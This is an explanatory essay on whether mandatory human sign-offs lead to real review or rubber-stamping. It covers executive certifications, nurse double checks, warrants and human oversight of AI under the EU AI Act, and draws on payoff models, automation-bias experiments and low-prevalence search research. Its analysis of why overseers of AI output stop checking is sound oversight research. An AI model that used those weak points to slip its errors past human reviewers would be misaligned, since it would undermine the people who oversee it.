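# Do mandatory human sign-offs produce real review or rubber-stamping?

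## Sign-off rules and what would count as real review

A certification requirement is a rule that a named person must sign, or state in some other form, that a piece of work is correct before it takes effect. Sign-offs, attestations and co-signatures are all certification requirements. The signer usually did not do the work. The preparer, who did, may be a subordinate, a colleague, a police officer or, increasingly, a computer system. These rules govern company accounts, hospital drugs, search warrants and some automated decisions, and in all these areas people complain that signers sign without looking. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the signer is there to do and what counts as looking.

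### Four signatures

Section 7241 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company that files public reports to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it is not materially false or misleading.

In many hospitals a second nurse must check certain dangerous drugs, such as intravenous insulin, before a colleague gives them. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, says in *Independent Double Checks* that the second nurse should work out the answer before hearing the colleague's. It also reports that some staff see the procedure as just a second signature.

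A police officer who wants to search a house sets out the grounds in a sworn statement, and a judge or magistrate decides whether they amount to probable cause. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court restated that the judge must be "neutral and detached" and not a "rubber stamp for the police", and that the judge's approval cannot be "a mere ratification of the bare conclusions of others".

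The newest of these signers is the person who oversees an AI system. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, the European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires a design that lets a human overseer understand the system's limits and disregard or reverse its output. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An overseer who must approve each output has a job much like the nurse's or the judge's, though not every duty to oversee includes a duty to sign.

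The four signers differ a good deal in what they could catch even if they tried. The nurse can redo the whole calculation in a minute or two. No chief executive can redo a company's accounts. The judge can see that a sworn statement gives too little reason for a search, but has only the officer's own account to go on, and a well-told lie looks the same on paper as the truth. (*Leon* leaves room for a later court to ask whether the officer lied.)

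### What a signature rule can do

A sign-off rule can have three separate effects. The signer may catch errors. The person preparing the work may take more care, knowing that someone will look at it. And if the work turns out to be wrong, a court, regulator or employer can hold the signer liable.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers who put a person into an automated decision seldom say what the person is for. They list nine possible purposes. One is correcting mistakes, but several others have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing the process down, preserving a job, or showing that somebody did something about the problem. They suspect that many of the humans now in such systems are there for that last reason. They argue that nobody can tell whether a rule has worked without knowing its purpose.

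Sign-offs can make preparers more careful, which is the easiest effect to overlook because it leaves nothing for the signer to find. There is some evidence of this from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the US court that approves wiretaps and other surveillance in intelligence cases. In its *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, the court told the Senate that government lawyers alter many applications before final submission and withdraw some altogether, often after an indication that a judge would refuse. The court is describing its own usefulness, so its account should be treated with some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. Sign-offs can also make preparers less careful. ISMP lists staff's belief that someone else will catch any mistake among the common causes of failed drug checks. A nurse who relies on the second check may do the first one less carefully,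 and if the second nurse is relying on the first, the two checks protect the patient less than one attentive person would have.

A signer can be held liable for a document without having read it. If a finance chief signs every quarterly report unopened, each certificate is still valid on its face, and investigators know whom to pursue if the accounts prove false, but the sign-off has not caught any errors. Fear of liability may lead signers to read, and a good deal of legislation seems to rest on that hope, but signers may equally well decide that the risk is small enough to accept.

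It matters whether the signer could have changed the outcome. Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be legitimate to hold someone responsible who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Where one of these is missing, they use the researchers M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an outcome that he or she had no real means of changing. Their starkest example, which involves no signature, is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and another vessel. Ten sailors died after the destroyer's helmsmen lost track of which station was steering, information that their screen displayed in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and went on buying a modified version of the same navigation system. A signature rule can put its signer in much the same position, for instance by giving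 a clerk authority on paper over a computer's decisions but no information with which to question them.

Warrants are at the other end. In *Leon* the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use evidence that officers seized in reasonable reliance on a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective. It also saw no basis for thinking that excluding the evidence would do much to deter careless judges. So any benefit from the judge's signature has to come mostly from the judge reading the application or the officer preparing it carefully. The holding may even make officers slightly less careful, since a signed warrant now gives them some protection against its defects.

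### Real review and rubber-stamping

Real review is examination that gives the signer a material chance of finding an error and acting on it. A signer is rubber-stamping if they would have approved the work whether or not it contained an error. Both definitions depend on what would have happened if the work had been wrong, regardless of the signer's effort. A signer who reads every page carefully but lacks the training to recognise a mistake is rubber-stamping. So is one who spots the mistake but has no authority to stop the work. An expert who glances at a page for twenty seconds is reviewing it if they would have noticed a misplaced decimal point.

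Three rates make this measurable. The error rate is the share of items put up for signature that contain an error. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the signer catches. The override rate is the share of all items that the signer rejects or changes. Pure rubber-stamping means a detection rate of zero. There is no general threshold at which the chance of catching an error becomes "material". A 30% detection rate might be well worth having for errors in expense claims but alarming for errors in chemotherapy doses.

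Approval rates are nearly useless for telling real review from rubber-stamping, though most arguments about rubber-stamping rely on them because they are the numbers that get published. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files are flawed. A signer who catches 80% of the flaws and raises no false alarms sends back 16 files and approves 984, or 98.4%. A signer who never reads the files approves 100%. The approval rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points, but the careful signer lets through 4 flawed files and the other lets through all 20.

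In general, if *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound files that the signer wrongly sends back, then

approval rate = 1 − *e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

With three unknowns and one published number, very different signers can produce the same figure.

| Signer | Flawed files in 1,000 | Flaws caught | Sound files sent back | Approval rate | Flawed files approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
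| Catches 80% of flaws | 20 | 16 | 0 | 98.4% | 4 |
| Never reads | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Sends back 16 files at random, unread | 20 | about 0 | about 16 | 98.4% | about 20 |
| Catches 8% of flaws in much worse work | 200 | 16 | 0 | 98.4% | 184 |

An organisation that judges its signers by their override rate encourages them to return files at random. A signer who does this will catch a few flawed files by luck, but is just as likely to return a sound file as a flawed one. A stricter test of real review is therefore whether flawed work is more likely than sound work to be returned.

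Small samples make it even harder to tell careful review from rubber-stamping. The careful signer has about a 45% chance of approving all of 50 files from the same pile.

The gap can vanish entirely if the preparer corrects the 16 returned files and resubmits them. The careful signer will then have approved all 1,000, the same as the signer who never reads. Similarly, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval rate of over 99%, long cited as proof that it was a rubber stamp, counts only final applications, according to the court. Connecticut Public (2013) reported that, by the court's own tally over three months in 2013, it required changes to 24.4% of applications before approving them. Judge James Boasberg gave a similar figure, about 20%, in remarks reported by MLex (2026). He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use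 a given computer.

Questions like that are hard to ask about an application one has not read, so the override rate is evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that nobody reads the applications. It does not show what share of flawed applications the court catches, because nobody outside the court knows how many were flawed, and a request for more explanation does not always mean the court found an error. *Lawfare*, a site on national security law, compared the court's record with that of ordinary criminal wiretaps, where judges refused 5 of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.96%. *Lawfare* thought the comparison made the surveillance court look tough. It might, if the two sets of applications were equally good to begin with, but approval rates cannot show whether they were.

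The share of errors left after review is a better guide, though it can be misleading too. Michigan once used a computer system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that 93% of the accusations the system made on its own were wrong, against 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The 44% figure alone doesn't show how well the reviewers did. If they faced the same mix of cases, 930 false accusations in every 1,000, and passed all 70 true ones, they let through only about 55 false ones and caught some 94%. But if 44% of the cases that reached them were false to begin with, they could have caught nothing. Telling which happened requires the error rate before review, which is the number most often missing.

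### What each kind of evidence can measure

Researchers usually measure a detection rate directly by planting errors, so that they know where the errors are. In a study that ISMP summarises, Grasha and colleagues (2001) put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and an independent second check caught 95%. Such a figure applies only to the kind of error tested. When Douglass and colleagues (2018) ran a simulated sepsis case with emergency and critical care nurses, double checks caught every wrong vial but only a third of the wrong doses. Another weakness of experiments is that participants may know someone is watching them and may meet errors far more often than in ordinary work.

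*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of test with a cheaper alternative, a checklist. An auditor can confirm that the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong) and has a stop button within reach, but an overseer who meets all these conditions can still miss every error. A study of whether overseers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly measures effectiveness directly, but such studies are expensive, need specialists to run them, and may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear result.

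Records of time spent are easier to get. They can show that no review took place, as when a signer approves a forty-page file in three seconds, but an hour with the file open is little evidence that the signer reviewed it.

Comparing outcomes before and after a sign-off rule changes gives the best evidence on whether the rule did any good overall. The comparison includes the effect of preparers taking more care, which an experiment on signers alone will miss, but it cannot separate that effect from others. If accounts improve after executives have to sign them, the executives may have started reading them, the accountants may have become more careful, or another part of the same law may be responsible.

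Researchers can also count the errors that signers missed by looking for those that surfaced after sign-off. Errors that signers caught are harder to count because they often leave no public trace once the preparer fixes them. Neither count includes errors that nobody ever discovers.

Court cases and scandals offer the most detail about what signers did, sometimes in their own sworn testimony, but they are the least useful evidence for estimating how often rubber-stamping happens, because they include only failures that came to light. Either signer in the 1,000-file example could end up in court, the careful one over any of 4 files and the other over any of 20, and someone who read only the judgment might struggle to tell which signer it concerned. An absence of scandals is no more informative. In a footnote to *Leon*, the Supreme Court acknowledged claims that some magistrates had become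 rubber stamps for the police but said it was "not convinced that this is a problem of major proportions". The footnote cites several studies but gives no figure for how many bad applications magistrates catch.

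## When checking pays for the person who signs

A signer who reads a file spends time now to avoid a penalty that may never come. Suppose the signer chooses a review time *t* to make this sum as large as possible:

*p* × *q* × *L* × *d*(*t*) − *c* × *t*

Here *p* is the error rate (written *e* in the approval-rate formula above) and *d*(*t*) is the detection rate after *t* minutes. *q* is the chance that somebody later traces a missed error to the signer, *L* is the penalty if they do, and *c* is the value of a minute of the signer's time. The formula gives the expected penalty the signer avoids by reading, minus the value of the time spent reading.

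Suppose 2% of a signer's files contain an error, and the signer would catch 70% of these errors by spending 20 minutes on each file. The signer's time costs $3 a minute, the penalty is $50,000, and the chance *q* that a missed error is traced to the signer is 0.05. Reading a file then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.05 × $50,000 × 0.7 = $35 in penalties but costs $60, so the signer signs without reading. If investigators get better at tracing errors and *q* rises to 0.2, reading saves $140 and the signer reads. If the preparer then becomes ten times more reliable, the saving falls to $14 and the signer stops reading again.

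Whether that matters depends on the harm to other people, which the signer's calculation leaves out. If each missed error costs the public $50,000, review prevents $700 of harm per file at the original error rate, and a law could reasonably require it. With the more reliable preparer, review prevents $70 of harm per file and takes $60 of time. If each missed error did only $10,000 of harm, reviewing that preparer's files would prevent $14 of harm per file, and requiring it would waste more than it saved.

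### Better preparers, less reading

Real signers can also read for just one minute, or five. Suppose each minute of reading finds about 6% of the remaining errors, which again gives 70% after 20 minutes. The signer in the opening example then does best to read for about three seconds. When *q* is 0.2, the signer's reading time depends on the preparer as follows.

| Flawed files in 1,000 | Minutes spent on each file | Flawed files approved |
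|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 20 | 23 | 5 |
| 10 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

The signer stops checking when another minute would save less than $3. That happens at the same number of remaining errors, however many there were at the start. So if the preparer improves and submits 5 flawed files instead of 40, the signer spends less time checking, but the finished work is no better.

When fewer files are flawed, more flawed files can even get through if a partial review finds nothing, for instance because the signer has to rebuild a whole calculation to check it. With 20 flawed files in 1,000, a 20-minute review pays and 6 get through. With 8, the review is worth only $56, too little to justify the time, so the signer stops reviewing and all 8 get through. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar sudden switches in a model of a worker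 who can do a task, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. Two workers who differ very slightly in their ability to spot the AI's errors can behave quite differently.

A higher penalty can make up for rarer errors, but only if it rises in proportion. At an error rate of 0.2%, the 20-minute review pays for the signer only if the penalty exceeds about $214,000. At 0.02%, the penalty would have to be over $2 million, which is more than most signers have.

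Rewards have the same problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider an employer who cannot see how hard a worker is checking an AI's output and pays according to whether the final answers are right. With a fixed sum per correct answer, the pay needed to keep the worker checking grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy can stop this growth, though cleverer rules might slow it. The proof includes rules that use random spot checks or comparisons between workers.

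Their remedy is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to any worker who corrects it. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors, even if the AI rarely makes its own. If 2% of the signer's files held a planted error and missing one cost $5,000, 20 minutes of reading would save $70 even with a nearly perfect preparer. The penalty can be smaller because whoever planted the error will always know if the signer missed it. But planted errors have to look like real ones, or signers may learn to catch only the planted ones.

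Predictable errors also make checking more worthwhile. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is reliably good at some tasks and reliably bad at others over AI whose rare errors could occur on any task. Suppose only 0.2% of files are wrong, but nine-tenths of the errors fall in one-tenth of the files and the signer knows which tenth. The error rate in that tenth is 1.8%, and each review there saves $126 on average. By reading only those files, the signer catches 63% of all the errors.

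Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension in hiring. A recruiter receives an AI's signal about a candidate and can make an effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. If that effort is worth a tenth of the value of a correct decision, the recruiter investigates only when the chance that the candidate is good lies between 10% and 90%. The recruiter is always right with a useless AI, because every candidate is in doubt and gets investigated, and with a perfect AI, because its signals are never wrong. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes accepts a signal that is 92% certain but wrong, so accuracy falls and then rises again as the AI improves.

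Dell'Acqua, who later tested the idea on professional recruiters, acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume a recruiter's investigation never fails. If it could fail, decisions made with the weakest AI would no longer be perfect, but the dip in accuracy would remain. The better AI never leaves the recruiter worse off; the loss falls on an employer who cares more about accuracy than about the recruiter's time.

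### Formal and real authority

For a signer who has not read the file, approving it is usually the safest decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects, some of them very bad, and recommends one. His superior can put effort into investigating too. If she learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best. If she learns nothing, overruling him would mean choosing a project without knowing which ones are bad, so she approves his favourite, which is usually tolerable to her. He then has real authority, though she keeps the right to refuse.

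A signer investigates harder when she stands to gain more by improving on her subordinate's proposal. If the subordinate finds his favourite project 90% of the time, and it is worth 60% as much to her as her own first choice, learning the facts herself adds 46% of the value of that first choice. If both figures are 95%, it adds less than 10%. She also investigates each subordinate less when she has more of them, and less when delay does more harm. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not investigate at all. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

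In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a clerk who can reverse a computer's decisions but knows nothing about the cases has only formal authority. They also note that subordinates may not propose what they expect a superior to refuse, which is a reason to be wary of override rates.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to this model. A person and an AI both investigate the projects, and an employer decides which of them gets the final say. The person works less as the AI improves, because the AI more often provides a good answer to fall back on. But the person generally works harder when they have the final say, because the AI cannot then overrule their findings. This is an argument for human sign-off even if the person is no better than the AI.

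Athey and colleagues also find cases where the employer would choose a worse AI to keep the person working. In one, the AI has the final say, and the person shares the employer's interests and would always find the right project without the AI. If the AI finds it with probability *E*, the person's effort drops so far that the pair succeeds with probability *E* + (1 − *E*)². That is 100% without the AI, 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 100% with a perfect one. But if people's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, the employer always prefers the better AI.

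### Naming the auditor

A signature rule mainly affects *q* and *L*, by making it easier to blame a particular person and giving that person more to lose. *Engagement Partner Identification* (Carcello and Santore, 2015) models a rule that an audit report must identify the partner who led the audit. The partner decides how much evidence to gather and whether to report aggressively. In the model, the partner does whatever is best for the firm unless aggressive reporting can damage the partner's own reputation. When it can, the partner gathers more evidence and the reports become more accurate. Carcello and Santore had reached the same result in 2011 for a rule requiring the partner's signature, according to a paper excerpted in Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*.

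Most audit firms opposed having to name partners. According to Posner, they argued that it would expose partners to more liability without improving audits. They could be right if the added liability were still too small to make more work worthwhile for partners, or if partners already did all the useful work. The US audit regulator eventually required firms to disclose the partner's name from 2017, but not to include the partner's signature.

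Under the rule, a partner whose personal reputation is at risk may report more conservatively than the firm would like, and Carcello and Santore expect both partners and firms to end up worse off. They do not conclude that the rule is good for society. The signer's calculation has the same bias. It includes a penalty for approving bad work but none for rejecting good work, so a frightened signer can avoid the penalty by returning anything that looks unusual.

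### Several signers

Suppose two people must sign, *q* is 0.2 and each faces the full $50,000 penalty. If one expects the other to read the file and catch 70% of the errors, a second reading can catch only the errors that remain. This lowers its value from $140 to $42, less than the $60 it costs, so the second person signs without reading. If each expects the other to read, neither does. Splitting the penalty weakens the incentive further. Three signers who each bear a third of it would save at most $47 each by reading, so none would read even if certain that the others had not.

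Aghion and Tirole find similar free riding among partners who share a project's profits, but it is not inevitable. When a little checking takes little effort but thorough checking takes a great deal, several people who each check a little may find more than one person would. Signers with different interests may also have more reason to check for themselves. A marketing department has less reason to rely on the manufacturing department's approval than on approval from someone in marketing.

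Naming the partner who signs an audit can weaken a colleague's incentive to report that partner's errors. In *What's in a Name?*, Basu and Shekhar (2021) model two partners at an audit firm, one of whom may take over the other's client and discover that the earlier report was wrong. If investors do not know which partner did which audit, the bad report also hurts the new partner's reputation, and exposing the colleague repairs it. If the reports carry names, the earlier report does not hurt the new partner's reputation, so the new partner has less to gain by speaking up. Basu and Shekhar find that naming can lower audit quality on balance, but only for clients who can apply a moderate amount of pressure. Clients who can apply a great deal of pressure get the report they want whether or not partners are named.

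### When it is safer not to know

It is often doubtful that finding an error leaves the signer better off, although the discussion so far has assumed it does. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who catches the AI's mistake has to redo the task, and the prospect of this extra work makes checking less attractive. A signer who finds an error may also miss a deadline or anger a superior.

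The problem is worse if the law punishes only signers who knew that the work was wrong. Someone who signs without reading knows of no errors, so they face no penalty that reading could help them avoid. Reading still costs $60, and in 1.4% of files it turns up an error that the signer must either deal with or knowingly approve. If dealing with an error costs the signer $1,000, reading costs an average of $74 per file. The signer would rather not read even if reading took no time, and a harsher penalty for knowing approval would not change that.

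Lawmakers can remove this incentive by making signers liable for errors that a careful reader would have found, or by punishing them for not reading. Congress took a step towards the second option in section 7241, which requires executives to certify that they have reviewed the company's report. An executive who signs without opening the report knows that this certification is false, even if the accounts are accurate.

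Tying liability to real authority has a related problem. Aghion and Tirole describe growing support among legal specialists for holding directors and parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities. Such a rule would let directors reduce their risk of liability by joining more boards, though it seems fair to people with too much to supervise.

### Pride, habit and the preparer's response

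Many people read what they sign because they think it is their job. In the opening example, checking costs $25 more than it saves, so a signer who would pay more than $25 to avoid feeling negligent will still read. According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon, professional norms alone will not hold people's attention when an AI rarely fails. That may be so, but it takes experiments to measure how strong those norms are. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement* reports one in which naming auditors reduced misreporting in a simulated market and adding a signature reduced it further. Since a signature does little to help trace an auditor whose name is already public, the extra effect probably came from something other than fear of getting caught.

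Signers may also misjudge the numbers. Few can know their own error rate, and someone who has just read about a colleague's prosecution may greatly overestimate *q* for a while.

The error rate may depend on whether anyone reads the work. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking makes people behave better where the wrong action is obvious in advance, as with embezzlement, but can discourage a subordinate whose job is to find good ideas. If accountants get careless when nobody reads their work, errors become more common until reading is worth the effort again. A computer system does not make more errors when its overseer stops reading, so the overseer may have no reason to resume until a serious error comes to light.

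The model makes several predictions that data can test:

1. Detection rates should rise when investigators trace errors more often or penalties increase. A small increase may do nothing if reading still does not pay.
2. With the stakes unchanged, signers should catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Final quality should improve by less than the preparer does.
3. Anything that makes checking quicker should raise the detection rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort.
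4. A second signer should catch fewer of the remaining errors than the same person would when signing alone, especially if the two share the blame.
5. Signers should read less where only knowing approval is punishable.
6. Penalties for missed errors alone should lead signers to send back more sound work.
7. Planting errors should make signers catch more real ones, provided they cannot tell the two apart.

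If pride or habit is what makes people read, detection rates should hardly move when penalties or the chance of tracing change.

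## Experiments on signatures, accountability and rare errors

Experiments can help separate the effects of conscience, fear of blame and habit, because a researcher can add a signature, an audience or a rarer kind of error without changing anything else.

### Signing first

The best-known experiments on signatures relied on data that turned out to be fabricated. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for $1 each and reported their scores on a mock tax form. 79% of those who signed at the bottom claimed too much, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In another, 13,488 customers of a US car insurer reported their odometer readings, which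 they had reason to understate. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

Governments took up the idea, and one local authority spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move a signature box. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with 5,794 people, none of which found an effect. One repeated the puzzle experiment with twelve times as many participants. The researchers also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the original experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

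All five original authors joined the replication, and the team posted the insurance data online. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, used the file to show that someone had made the numbers up. Miles driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 and ended abruptly there, so about as many people had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000. Thousands of customers had supposedly written down their mileage by hand without favouring round numbers. Half the records were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The bloggers could not tell from the file who had done it. The journal retracted the paper that year.

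*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, 2023) then presented evidence that someone had also moved rows by hand between groups in the puzzle experiment, and that the out-of-place rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction. Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, had handled that experiment's data. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after investigating her work, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She has denied falsifying data.

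The replications compared two places to sign. The evidence on whether signing is better than not signing is thin. Kristal and colleagues mention two experiments in which a signature at the bottom did no better than none, but one is the puzzle experiment with the altered data. The other had 444 people report dice rolls. In Guatemala, an extra signature prompt before an online tax form made no difference, though the form already had a signature box at the end. By contrast, *Collective Honesty?* reports a small experiment with a puzzle task in which 2 of 20 people who signed at the top over-reported, compared with 9 of 23 who signed nothing. If one more signer had over-reported, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

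All these people were signing for their own claims. Someone who certifies another person's work can be honest and still wrong, because they may believe the work is fine without having checked it. A signature that makes people more honest would help mainly where the signer has to state that they checked the work.

### Oaths that name the act

A promise to be honest does seem to help a little. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and US. Participants earned money in an online sorting task, reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross as a "tax". They could under-report without penalty. The researchers measured tax compliance as the share of actual income that people declared.

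Average compliance was 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% with one. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, raising compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The table shows some of the best and worst oaths.

| Oath | Income declared | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to be honest about final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
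| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% |
| Plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Plain promise, made to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most effective oath named the act that people might lie about. Appeals to character and trust did little. A specific promise may leave people less room to tell themselves that a small exaggeration doesn't count. Still, no oath did significantly better than the plain promise after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the ranking of wordings is less certain than the finding that oaths help.

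Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box usually made little difference. On average, people who retyped it declared 86.7% of their income, and those who ticked a box declared 85.8%. For the most effective oath, though, the figures were 92.4% and 86.9%. People also declared slightly more if they took the oath just before reporting their income than if they took it before the sorting task.

If the same holds for sign-offs, a nurse who has to write "I worked out this dose from the prescription" is more likely to have done the calculation than one who ticks "checked". This is an extrapolation, because participants in the tax game had no work to review.

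Other experiments find modest effects too. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average reduction across several studies, although in one of them the oath made people less honest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when future managers could sign a truth-telling oath. The oath more than halved lies told at the other person's expense, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both sides. This is worrying for sign-offs, because a false "I have reviewed this" often benefits both the signer, who saves time, and the preparer, who gets approval. The harm may fall on a patient or an investor whom neither will meet.

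### Having to explain oneself

A signature usually also means that the signer may later have to justify the decision. Psychologists call this accountability, and they have studied it much more than signatures. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also has to be well informed, want an accurate answer, and care more about how people reached their decision than about how it turned out.

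There are good reasons for each condition. Someone who learns only afterwards that they must explain a decision tends to defend it. Someone who knows what the audience wants to hear can save effort by agreeing. Someone judged only on results may look for the choice that is easiest to excuse. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability almost always affects decisions, but not always for the better.

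Many sign-off rules meet the first condition, because signers know in advance that their name will be on the document. Few meet the second, because signers often know what others want from them. A finance chief knows that colleagues want the report to go out on time, and a second nurse who has heard the first nurse's answer knows that agreeing will avoid trouble. Liability rules often fail the third, since prosecutors and plaintiffs usually act only after something has gone wrong. Asking signers how they checked a file would come closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend, especially if signers could also be asked after a decision that turned out well.

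Some evidence of the second problem comes from experienced professionals. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, and did not always lead them to rely on the most accurate information.

Accountability has also reduced errors in tasks where people supervise a machine. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment on such errors in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. They had to keep an aircraft symbol on target while responding to gauges and points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced most of the 100 events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but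 that the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking it gave the right instruction 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid still improved their total score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, so an employer who looked only at total scores would not notice these errors.

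In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar task and told some participants that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as staying on target, did not have the same effect. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what people expect to answer for, so a signer whose manager asks only about late files may sign on time more often but review no more carefully.

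A later experiment had 52 students tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. According to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students with the worse aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those the researchers made accountable.

Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Perhaps professionals already feel accountable for their work, and an experimenter's instruction adds little.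 That would fit the suggestion that people check more out of pride than because of the threat of blame. But the researchers noticed the link between feeling accountable and checking only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots do more of both.

Naming the signer is another way to make someone accountable, and it raised audit quality in an experimental market run by Brown, Gissel and Vitalis. Comparing real audits from before and after partners had to sign is a better test, because real partners' careers are at stake.

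### Errors that hardly ever occur

Even a signer who wants to find errors misses a larger share of them when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage, and varied how many of the images contained a tool. The last column is the product of the two rates.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 images |
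|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It matches the payoff model's prediction that detection rates fall as errors get rarer. When tools became 50 times rarer, missed tools became only about 12 times rarer.

People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare for two reasons. They stop looking sooner, and they set a higher threshold for reporting a target, so they miss more real ones but raise fewer false alarms. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the higher threshold accounts for the effect statistically, while people's ability to tell targets from clutter stays about the same. The researchers tried several ways of persuading people to lower the threshold, and most failed.

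Some of the misses may be slips. Someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder images even when they could correct themselves. Letting signers withdraw an approval within a minute or so is probably worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort, but it will not help a signer who never saw the error.

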